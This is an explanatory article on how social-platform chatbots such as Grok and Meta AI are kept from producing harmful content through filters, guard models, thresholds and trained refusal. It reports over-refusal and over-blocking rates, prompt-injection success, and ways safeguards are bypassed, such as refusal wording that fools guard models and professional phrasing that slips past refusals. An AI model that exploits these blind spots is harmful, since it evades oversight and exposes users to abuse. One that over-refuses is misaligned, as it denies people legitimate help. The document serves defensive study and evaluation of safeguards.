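# Output filters and trained limits in chatbots on social platforms

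## Where can a platform stop a chatbot from producing harmful content?

Several social platforms now run chatbots inside their own apps. Each chatbot uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and produces an answer piece by piece. Many chatbots can also make or edit pictures. Some of their output is harmful, such as abuse aimed at an ethnic group, a fake nude of a real person, encouragement of a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or a false accusation. A platform can stop such output at several points between the user's message and the published answer, and different people control different points.

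### Who runs which chatbot

Grok is the chatbot on X, formerly Twitter. Elon Musk's AI company xAI develops it, and X and xAI have had the same owner since a merger in 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), the combined company listed its shares in June 2026 and the AI business was renamed SpaceXAI in July. The old name is still widely used, and the company treats the two names as interchangeable.

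Grok also has its own app and website. In a consumer FAQ that predates the SpaceX deal, xAI (2025) said its own terms of service covered the app and website, while X's terms covered Grok on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, counts three variants of Grok and argues that each is either part of X's service or a system related to it.

Meta AI is the assistant from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. Fortune (2026) reports that it runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark. People can use it in those apps or in a separate Meta AI app. My AI is a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Snapchat's owner, Snap, launched it in 2023 using a model from OpenAI. Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, many written by users. It is more a companion service than a social network, though users publish characters for strangers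 to talk to.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a stranger on X posts a photograph of a woman outside a courthouse and writes that she robbed a charity. Another user replies, tags @grok, and asks who she is and whether the story is true. Checking claims and asking about pictures are both typical uses of Grok. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and replies from the spring of 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests came inside existing threads.

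Before the model runs, X's software gathers the question, posts from the thread, and perhaps the photograph. Grok can also search public posts and the web in real time, according to X's help page. The platform decides who may call the chatbot, how often, and what goes in with the question. The woman has no say in this unless the photograph came from her own account. In that case, she could have made the account private, which keeps its posts out of Grok's answers.

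Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025. X had set undisclosed usage limits, which were tighter for people who do not pay, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the missing replies were due to safety decisions.

An *input filter*, if the operator runs one, comes next. It is a separate check that can stop a user's request before the model answers. Many filters are built on a *guard model*, a language model trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Stopping a request here takes little computation and prevents the model from generating any harmful text. Input filters work best when the purpose is clear from the question alone. The courthouse question looks innocent, and any harmful content will be in the answer. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*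 (2025) describes filters that look for narrow topics in biological and chemical weapons and return a brief message declining to answer. By August 2026 the filters also covered self-harm and *CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), according to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). CSAM is illegal almost everywhere, including in many countries when AI makes it. These filters run only "on some deployment surfaces", which SpaceXAI does not name.

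If the request passes, the operator's software puts a *system prompt* before it, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. These might be to keep replies short, never to name private people in photographs, or to be rude. An operator can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model, so this control is very quick to change but also easy to get wrong. The same model can behave differently in the Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X because each has its own prompts, which SpaceXAI publishes. A system prompt can also make a model more likely to produce harmful content. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit that used system prompts encouraging misuse. The violation rate was 0.16 for Grok 4 and 0.32 for Grok 4.20, and xAI attributed the rise to the newer model being better at following instructions.

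The model then answers or declines. A *model-level safeguard* is a limit trained into the model itself, usually through *refusal training*, in which developers use examples and rewards to make the model decline requests that break a policy. *Safe completion* is a newer approach that rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer the policy allows, instead of having it simply accept or refuse the request. In the courthouse case, a flat refusal would be silly. A good safe completion would set out what news reports establish about the charity and leave out the woman's name.

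A model's developer controls its training. For Grok and Meta AI, the developer and the platform belong to the same group. Snap launched My AI on another company's model, so Snap could write the instructions and add filters but had far less control over the training.

If the user had asked for an altered version of the photograph, Grok 4.20 would have called a separate image generator, Grok Imagine. To prevent a harmful image, either the language model has to refuse to pass on the request, or the image generator needs its own limits.

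An *output filter* is a separate check that blocks, replaces or holds a chatbot's text or image before people see it. Typically it scores the output and blocks anything above a *threshold* set by the service's operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content. The output filter is the first safeguard that checks the answer itself, so it can catch a slur or a nude image that the request gave no sign of. It is much less useful against a politely worded false statement that the woman went to prison.

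X has an additional point of control that an ordinary chatbot lacks, because the chatbot's answer must be published as a post. The platform can hold the answer back, allow text but not images, keep the bot out of some threads, or switch off its account. These rules are blunt, but they do not depend on a model or filter judging the content correctly. Meta gives users some of this control in its test of public Meta AI replies on Threads, where they can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*.

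Once a chatbot has posted an answer, the only remaining measures are reports, corrections and removal. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, directs people to X's reporting tools for anything Grok posts there, and to an email address for other serious problems with Grok. Other users may add a correction through *Community Notes*, X's system in which users write and rate corrections shown under posts. These measures all come after someone has seen the answer, and deleting it does not remove screenshots. A missing reply was not necessarily removed by moderators. When Mei and colleagues rechecked their sample of Grok replies after 48 hours, about 15% were gone, and in most of the cases they spot-checked, the post that had prompted the reply was gone too.

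The *combined system* is the model, its instructions, its filters and the rules for posting, as users meet them together. Its safety can differ greatly from that of the model alone. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the model likely reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological dangers before safeguards, but that the remaining risk was acceptable once the model ran inside Meta AI. At its release in August 2026, Grok 4.6 was available to programmers and in office software, and SpaceXAI planned to bring it to X later. A good score for Grok 4.6 therefore did not measure what people on X were using that month.

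### Strict or loose, filter or trained limit

Each of these safeguards sometimes lets harmful content through and sometimes stops harmless content. Stopping harmless content is called *over-blocking* when a filter does it and *over-refusal* when the model does it. Either error rate alone is a poor measure of a safeguard, since a filter that blocked everything would let no harmful content through. SpaceXAI reports both rates for its own cybersecurity test. With safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused and refused none of the benign ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied with 25.0% and refused 1.1%.

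Even small percentages amount to many posts on a social platform. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, an unusually busy week. If Grok answered 62% of them, it posted about 4.4 million replies, and a filter that wrongly stopped 1% of harmless replies would have blocked about 44,000 that week. Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of the requests in their sample as harassment. At that rate, Grok would have received about 28,000 harassing requests in the same week. The two samples come from different months, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

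A platform can decide where to put a safeguard separately from how much it should stop. Output filters and trained limits can each be strict or permissive.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Output filter** | Low threshold, many subjects; blocks doubtful text and images | High threshold, few subjects; blocks only flagrant cases |
| **Trained limit** | Model declines doubtful requests or answers them very cautiously | Model declines only when the intent to do serious harm is plain |

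A platform can combine trained limits and filters as it likes. It could put a strict output filter on a permissive model, which would give users frank answers with frequent gaps. If it used a cautious model with no filter, any harmful content that training failed to prevent would reach users. Strictness can also vary by subject. xAI trains Grok 4.20 to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, without over-refusing "sensitive or controversial queries", which is a fairly loose standard for most conversation. For restricted chemical and biological knowledge, it adds an input filter that refuses almost every direct request.

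### Public replies and private chats

A chatbot on a social platform can answer in a *public reply*, which is posted in a thread where others can see it, or in a private chat, which only the person who asked can see. X offers both. Tagging @grok produces a public reply, and a button on a post opens a private chat. Meta has mostly kept to private chats. In July 2026, people on Threads could message Meta AI one-to-one, but its public replies were still a test that had begun in five countries, according to Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*.

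Social networks depend heavily on user reports to spot new forms of abuse, but xAI concedes in its framework that such reports are less useful for AI because most of its use is private. In a private chat, the only witness may be the person who asked for the harmful material, or a child who does not recognise it as harmful. xAI says it monitors Grok's public exchanges on X and responds quickly to the risks it finds there. Its FAQ also mentions automated classifiers and review by a limited number of staff, which are about the only substitutes for user reports. Grok users can make a private conversation public by creating a link to it, and a search engine may index the conversation if they share the link openly.

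A chatbot's harmful public reply is dangerous because many people could see it, though most replies get few views. Mei and colleagues found that replies had a median of 20 views after 48 hours, compared with 39,304 for the posts that opened the threads. The mean for replies was 147, so a small number of them draw most of the views. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, warns in *Grok and @grok on X* that harmful content from the account can reach millions of users instantly. Few replies spread that widely, but a platform has to design its safeguards for those that do. Common Sense Media also found weaker content rules on the @grok account than in the Grok app, although the account's larger potential audience would suggest stricter ones.

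A thread also exposes the chatbot to text that neither the user nor the operator wrote. Somebody can plant instructions in a post, hoping a chatbot will follow them, which is known as prompt injection. In AgentDojo, a test of such attacks on models that carry out tasks with software tools, they succeeded against Grok 4.20 at a rate of 0.33. The rate could be higher or lower in reply threads, which are a different setting. Public threads have another weakness that takes no technical skill to exploit, because when one person gets an abusive answer from the bot, everyone reading can copy the request.

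Social platforms also hold photos of potential victims, often with their names attached, whereas someone misusing a stand-alone chatbot has to find a photo and upload it. Fortune reports that when Meta released its image generator in July 2026, the company let users apply AI edits to photos that other people had posted on public Instagram accounts. The most serious misuse involves *non-consensual intimate images*, which are sexual or undressed images of real people made or shared without their consent, including images made by AI. If the person is a child, the image is CSAM.

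Many users of these services are children. xAI's FAQ sets a minimum age of 13 for Grok and requires a parent's permission for users up to 17. Meta AI is also open to users as young as 13, according to Common Sense Media. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with teenage accounts, the website did not check ages and the app relied on whatever age the user typed in. A platform could give a 14-year-old a lower filter threshold and a different system prompt from an adult's, but only if it knows the user's age.

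## How does an output filter work, and what does it miss?

The simplest output filters search a chatbot's answer for banned words, and the most elaborate use a second language model to check the answer, sometimes together with the user's request. Outsiders can rarely test a platform's own filter separately from its chatbot, so researchers mostly study filters that anyone can download.

### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

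The oldest kind of filter is a word list. The operator lists slurs and other banned terms, and the software blocks any answer that contains one. A list costs almost nothing to run, and the operator can add a new slur within minutes. But it blocks a history lesson that quotes a slur, and it lets through an insult made of ordinary words.

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives the whole text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A guard model is a full language model that usually returns a label such as "unsafe", often with the type of harm, and the label's probability can serve as a score. Guard models handle meaning better than the other two kinds of filter but cost far more to run.

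In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a word list, a classifier and three guard models on the same hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The harmless cases resembled hate, with people quoting abuse to condemn it, for example, or swearing in delight. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Each cell below gives the share of harmless cases the filter flagged, then the share of hateful cases it missed.

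| Filter | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B version | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

In English, the word list did worse than random guessing. A longer list cut misses to 45.7% but raised false alarms to 70.2%. The guard models did much better but still fell well short of people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, PolyGuard scored 0.87 in English and individual human annotators scored 0.99. The test cases were deliberately hard, so error rates on everyday chatbot answers should be much lower. The test also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to check requests to a chatbot. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq,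 a company that develops detection systems, though they tested none of its products.

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model to act as the filter. Hu tested this in *Safety-Flag* (2026) on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and the results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including someone's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. On average, the general models flagged 33% of the harmless items, and four dedicated guard models each flagged fewer. But one of the four, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items, and its policy covers only four types of harm.

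A guard model works poorly on any harm outside its categories. For reply threads, the most important example is falsehood. A filter has no record of the facts to check an answer against, and *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that a larger ShieldGemma model flagged at most 6% of misinformation requests in any of six languages.

### Checking images

Platforms use hash matching to find illegal images that investigators already know about. Software turns each known image into a short string of numbers called a hash. Child-protection organisations share lists of these hashes, so a platform can look for the images without holding copies of them. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The operator sets how close two hashes must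 be to count as a match.

A hash list only contains images that somebody has already found and reported, so it won't include an image that a chatbot has just generated. For chatbots, hash matching is mainly useful for checking photographs that users upload for editing and for stopping known AI-made images from circulating again.

New images need a classifier, which scores a picture for features such as nudity or the apparent age of the people in it. Swimwear, breastfeeding, medical pictures and adults who look young are difficult to classify. Consent is even harder to judge because it isn't visible in the image. A nude that an adult chose to publish and a fake nude of a classmate can get the same score.

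The platform can also compare the finished picture with the one the user uploaded. If the upload shows a clothed woman and the edited version shows her undressed, a filter can block the edit without knowing anything else about her. CSAM classifiers are difficult to train and test because the law in most countries tightly restricts who may possess the necessary images.

### Scores and thresholds

An output filter scores each reply, and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking. Suppose a chatbot posts 10 million replies in a week, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are harmful. At the chosen threshold, the filter catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 9,500 harmful replies, misses 500 and blocks 49,950 harmless ones, so about 84% of its blocks are mistakes.

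This filter wrongly blocks only one harmless reply in 200, but harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so most of the replies it blocks are harmless. If 1% of replies were harmful instead of 0.1%, about 34% of the same filter's blocks would be mistaken.

Now suppose the operator moves the threshold. With a higher threshold, the filter catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. With a lower one, it catches 99% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. These rates are invented too.

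| Threshold | Harmful replies stopped | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Mistaken share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,995 | 38% |
| Middle | 9,500 | 500 | 49,950 | 84% |
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 199,800 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about 30 more harmless replies for each additional harmful reply stopped. Lowering it from middle to low blocks about 375. That many might be acceptable for stopping a sexual image of a child, but it is far too many for stopping a rude remark. A platform therefore needs different thresholds for different harms.

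Hu expresses the same trade-off as a formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of content is harmful and both errors count equally. With the error rates Hu measured, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo-2-7B is the better choice even though it misses half of all harmful content. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted errors are 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen2.5-32B is the better choice.

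Real filters can be compared fairly only if one of the two error rates is held fixed. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lets each filter flag no more than 5% of safe items. At that limit, the strict mode of Qwen3Guard caught 66.3% of harmful responses and Iris, the paper's own system, caught 93.2%. But 5% is a high limit, because in the invented example a filter that reached it would block almost 500,000 harmless replies a week.

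Operators can barely adjust the threshold on some filters. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were almost exactly zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values would change few verdicts. When the researchers limited it to 1% false alarms, it caught only about a tenth of the harmful content it had caught before.

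Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can block or allow. When Sabadin and colleagues counted that label as a block for the smallest version of the model, it flagged 78–85% of harmless look-alikes in ten of the eleven languages, up from 40–50%. A filter is least reliable on answers that score close to its threshold, where small scoring errors cause both wrong blocks and misses. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, therefore train the chatbot itself to avoid answers that score near the threshold.

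### Checking an answer while the model writes it

In a private chat, the answer usually appears a few words at a time. A filter that waits for the complete answer has the most information, but the user has to wait too. Checking partial answers avoids the delay, but Li, Sheng and colleagues point out in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) that filters trained on complete answers do worse on incomplete ones.

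The smallest unit a filter can check is a token, which is a word or part of a word. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that checking single tokens leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms because each token carries too little meaning. The SentGuard system checks each completed sentence while the model continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates from the partial answer whether the likely continuation will be harmful, so it can intervene before the harmful part appears.

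Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a similar kind of prediction in the filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. A language model turns these rules into many artificial training examples, so the developers can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating more examples. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Stopping the answer also depends on the surrounding software, and during testing a fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

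X publishes a public reply all at once, so an output filter can check the complete text first, which delays the post slightly. In a private chat that shows text as it is generated, the user may already have read the first harmful sentence when the filter stops the second.

### Cascades

Running a large guard model on every answer takes a lot of computing. Sharma and colleagues ran one classifier on all requests and another on all answers. The two classifiers together added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the chatbot refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

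A cascade uses less compute because a light check screens every output and passes only the doubtful ones to a stronger, slower check. Since the light check does not block anything by itself, the operator can set a very low threshold for flagging outputs without annoying users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that succeeds Anthropic's earlier filters. Its light check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot's model already computes as it writes. During training, the probe's score is averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. If the score is high enough, a separate guard model also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

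This cascade ran in the background on a month of real Claude traffic, from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The cascade added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did.

The final cascade's saving in computing is much more impressive than its improvement in refusals, which was probably smaller than the difference between its 0.05% and the earlier 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation. A single guard model checking every exchange refused 0.038%, fewer than the final cascade.

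Social platforms are unlikely to match these refusal rates. Both generations of Anthropic's filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which few people ask a chatbot about. Insults, sex and politics come up constantly, and the line between acceptable and harmful content is much less clear. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a platform that rents its model from another company may not have.

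### Context, slang and satire

The reply "Yes, that's him" is harmless under a photograph of a footballer, but it could ruin someone's life if a user has asked whether the man in a photograph is a rapist. A filter that checks only the reply cannot tell these cases apart. Checking the reply together with the request helps. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate request and reply filters with one that checked both together, testers found fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt. In a public thread, the filter would also need to check the earlier posts and any pictures.

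Sometimes even the whole text is not enough to judge whether a message is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about their chats. It is alarming if it comes from an unknown adult, but innocent if it comes from an older sister planning a surprise present. A filter needs information about who is speaking, and getting that information means analysing more of people's private conversations.

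Slang causes filters both to miss abuse and to flag harmless messages. A filter misses insults newer than its training data, and it can flag slurs that the people they target have reclaimed and use among themselves. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. Dialect can also cause false flags. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Loosening the filter for everyone would be a poor remedy, because speakers of the dialect are also targets of abuse and would lose protection.

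Satire is difficult for filters because it imitates what it mocks. A chatbot asked to parody a bigot will produce sentences that look bigoted, and only the exaggeration or the setting shows that they are a joke. Filters already make mistakes in the simpler case of people who quote hate to oppose it. The smallest Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of those sentences. Filters can also misjudge mock insults. Another study that Sabadin and colleagues review found that a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

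### Languages other than English

Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages. But in tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the 8B version missed far more veiled hate in Arabic, and in Hindi written in Latin letters as many people type it online, than in English. The 8B version was far better than the smallest one at telling hateful cases from harmless ones in nine of the languages tested, but hardly better in Arabic and Hindi.

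The word list's Hindi entries were in a different script from the Hindi sentences it checked, so it flagged none of them, harmful or harmless. A platform that used this list and published only its wrongful blocks would appear to treat Hindi speakers best while giving them no protection.

Filters also flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that they can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, whatever the text says. Although PolyGuard's training data included Arabic, it flagged a larger share of harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. It also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

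### Refusal wording as a false sign of safety

Guard models learn from labelled conversations, and they can learn the wrong pattern from the labels. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular training set called WildGuardMix. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful requests, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model can therefore do well in training by treating refusal wording as proof that a response is safe, even though a chatbot can apologise, decline and then supply the harmful material anyway.

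To measure the effect, the researchers added refusal wording to 282 harmful answers from one test set and 394 from another, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. They then compared the verdicts of nine guard models before and after the change. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, did worst. On the smaller set, its verdict switched from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of the answers, compared with 0.7% when the researchers added neutral sentences instead. It had detected only 67.4% of the harmful answers to begin with, so the refusal wording eliminated more than half of its correct detections.

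Two guard models whose training data had more varied safe answers lost only about 5%, close to their loss with neutral sentences. The training data is therefore a likely cause, although the models also differ in other ways. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, so using a smaller model to save money can make a filter less reliable.

The flaw is at least partly fixable. When Feng and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in seven of the guard models, the average failure rate on the smaller set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same. All these results come from test sets with inserted sentences, so a platform can't use them to estimate how often its own chatbot writes such mixed answers.

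### Judging the answer instead of the request

A filter that checks only requests will block a dangerous request even when the model would have replied with a warning, and blocking it in that case protects nobody. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a filter designed to avoid this. It uses the model's internal states to predict whether the coming answer will be harmful, and it counts refusals and warnings as safe.

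In tests on two models that accept both pictures and text, OutGuard wrongly blocked 6–7% of the safe cases and missed 1–6% of the harmful ones. Four existing filters wrongly blocked 62–100% of the safe cases.

Most of that gap seems to come from the training labels. When Li and Zhan retrained one of the rival filters on OutGuard's data, with labels based on the answers, its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 63–64% to 11–13%. Access to the answer does not guarantee good decisions, since another rival filter checked finished answers and still blocked about two thirds of the safe cases.

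OutGuard did less well on unfamiliar material, where it wrongly blocked 21–26%. It also blocked 58–63% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process. The competing systems did worse, blocking 71–100% of those requests, but most users would still find OutGuard very frustrating.

### Can a filter catch everything?

A filter is most useful when it catches what the model would otherwise get wrong. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of them when they were worded indirectly. Four guard models, each set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, caught between 4% and 55% of those 340. All four were better at catching requests that Gemma refused anyway. Combining filters did not help much, because they tended to miss the same requests. The guard models checked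 only the requests, whereas an output filter could also have checked the harmful answers.

Filters also have a theoretical limit. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argue that no filter much weaker than the model can catch everything, because a capable model can work with meaning that the filter cannot recover. These are worst-case results, partly about specially constructed models, and they do not show that filters fail on ordinary traffic or on harm that is easy to recognise in the answer.

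## How are limits trained into a model, and what can undo them?

Filters check text after a user or a model has written it, while training changes what the model writes. A newly built language model has no limits on what it writes. It has only learned to continue text, and the text it learned from includes slurs, threats and bad advice. Developers add limits in a later stage called post-training. These limits are small changes spread across billions of numbers inside the model, so developers can't open and edit them as a list of rules.

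### From a written policy to a trained model

Training teaches a model only the limits its developer chooses to include, so the developer starts by writing a policy. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a short policy under which the model should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others, for example through violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud or hacking. xAI requires clear intent because a model has little information about a user's situation, which makes malice hard to tell from curiosity. The card also lists twelve kinds of serious crime that xAI tests for. Hate speech, harassment and sexual images of adults are not on that list, although they are major problems on social platforms.

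Next, developers collect many requests with a good answer to each and train the model to imitate the answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes examples of good responses to both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless ones matter because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

For Grok 4.20, released in 2026, xAI used examples that also contain reasoning about the policy. It compares its method to deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain how deliberative alignment works in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Developers give a request and the relevant part of the policy to a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a second model throws out examples whose answers break the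 policy. Then the developers train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to learn what the policy contains.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. In its recorded reasoning, the model classifies this as a request for help with theft, which the policy forbids. It then declines to help and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

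The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers to many requests, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. xAI used both harmful and harmless requests at this step to make Grok 4.20 better at telling which requests to refuse. It also used the model to generate adversarial versions of requests, with the tricks people use to get around refusals. To discourage deception and flattery, xAI has another language model judge how serious the behaviour is, and lowers the answer's score accordingly.

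### Why refusal training is brittle

Traditional refusal training teaches a model either to answer fully or to refuse. Which it does depends on the user's apparent purpose, and small changes in wording can change what that purpose appears to be.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that wording can determine whether o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gives an answer. They asked it twice for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in a single sentence when it was worded more bluntly. Someone with bad intentions could have got the details by sounding professional, even though o3 would have refused a curious teenager who asked clumsily.

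Many requests on a social platform are just as ambiguous. A question about how stalkers find people's addresses might come from a stalker or from a woman hiding from one. A model that always answers in full would help the stalker, but refusing every time would fail the woman.

### What safe completion rewards

Safe completion bases the limit on the content of the answer rather than on the user's apparent purpose. Suppose someone asks which methods car thieves use most. Under OpenAI's older policy, the model would refuse because the question looked too much like a request for advice on committing a crime. With safe completion, it can give a broad overview of well-known methods, which is enough for a worried car owner, and leave out anything detailed enough to follow. If the user has announced a plan to steal a car, the model should refuse even the overview.

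OpenAI's policy now asks whether an answer would make it materially easier to do harm. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer that fully follows the policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and a borderline answer scores in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. Here are invented scores for possible answers to the car-thief question.

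| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with tips on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Yuan and colleagues say the goal is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but because the scores are multiplied, a response with a small violation can score higher than a compliant one if it is helpful enough. The grader has to mark small violations harshly to prevent this.

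OpenAI used safe completion to train GPT-5. xAI reports using similar techniques for Grok 4.20 in "certain domains", which it does not name.

### Does safe completion work better?

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe completion. The versions had the same design, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. The researchers also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but these differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is much better evidence about the training method.

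The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. About two thirds concerned illegal activity and 14% hate. Each model answered every request four times. A grading model labelled each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, then rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

In the controlled pair, safe completion gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear. The two versions were about equally safe overall on plainly harmless and malicious requests, though safe completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its helpfulness scores were a little higher for harmless and unclear requests, and more than a full point higher for malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious requests probably comes from better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

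The differences between the products were larger. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on unclear requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

OpenAI also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
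|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair supports the claim that the model became much more helpful with no loss of safety. The evidence for a large safety gain comes mostly from the product comparison, where the cause is less certain. Reviewers considered about one in ten answers from the better models unsafe or borderline unsafe, although the requests were riskier than ordinary traffic.

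Safe completion seems to make the remaining failures less serious. In the controlled pair, reviewers gave the worst safety rating to a third fewer answers from the model trained with safe completion. OpenAI separately tested o3 and GPT-5 Thinking on 620 biology requests, most of which could lead to dangerous answers. Of the answers it labelled unsafe, the grading model rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

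These results come from one company testing its own models, mostly with its own grader. Safe completion is also better suited to harms where the danger comes from the details, as with car theft. A racist joke has no safe, less detailed version, so the model can only decline and perhaps offer a different joke. The safe-completion model in the controlled pair was still noticeably safer on malicious requests involving hate.

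### System prompts can strengthen or weaken a limit

A trained limit is a tendency, and the text a model reads just before answering can strengthen or weaken it. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI put the refusal policy in the system prompt, ahead of any instructions from outside developers. It reports that the model then refused far more harmful requests. Adding a warning about jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's limits, greatly reduced their success.

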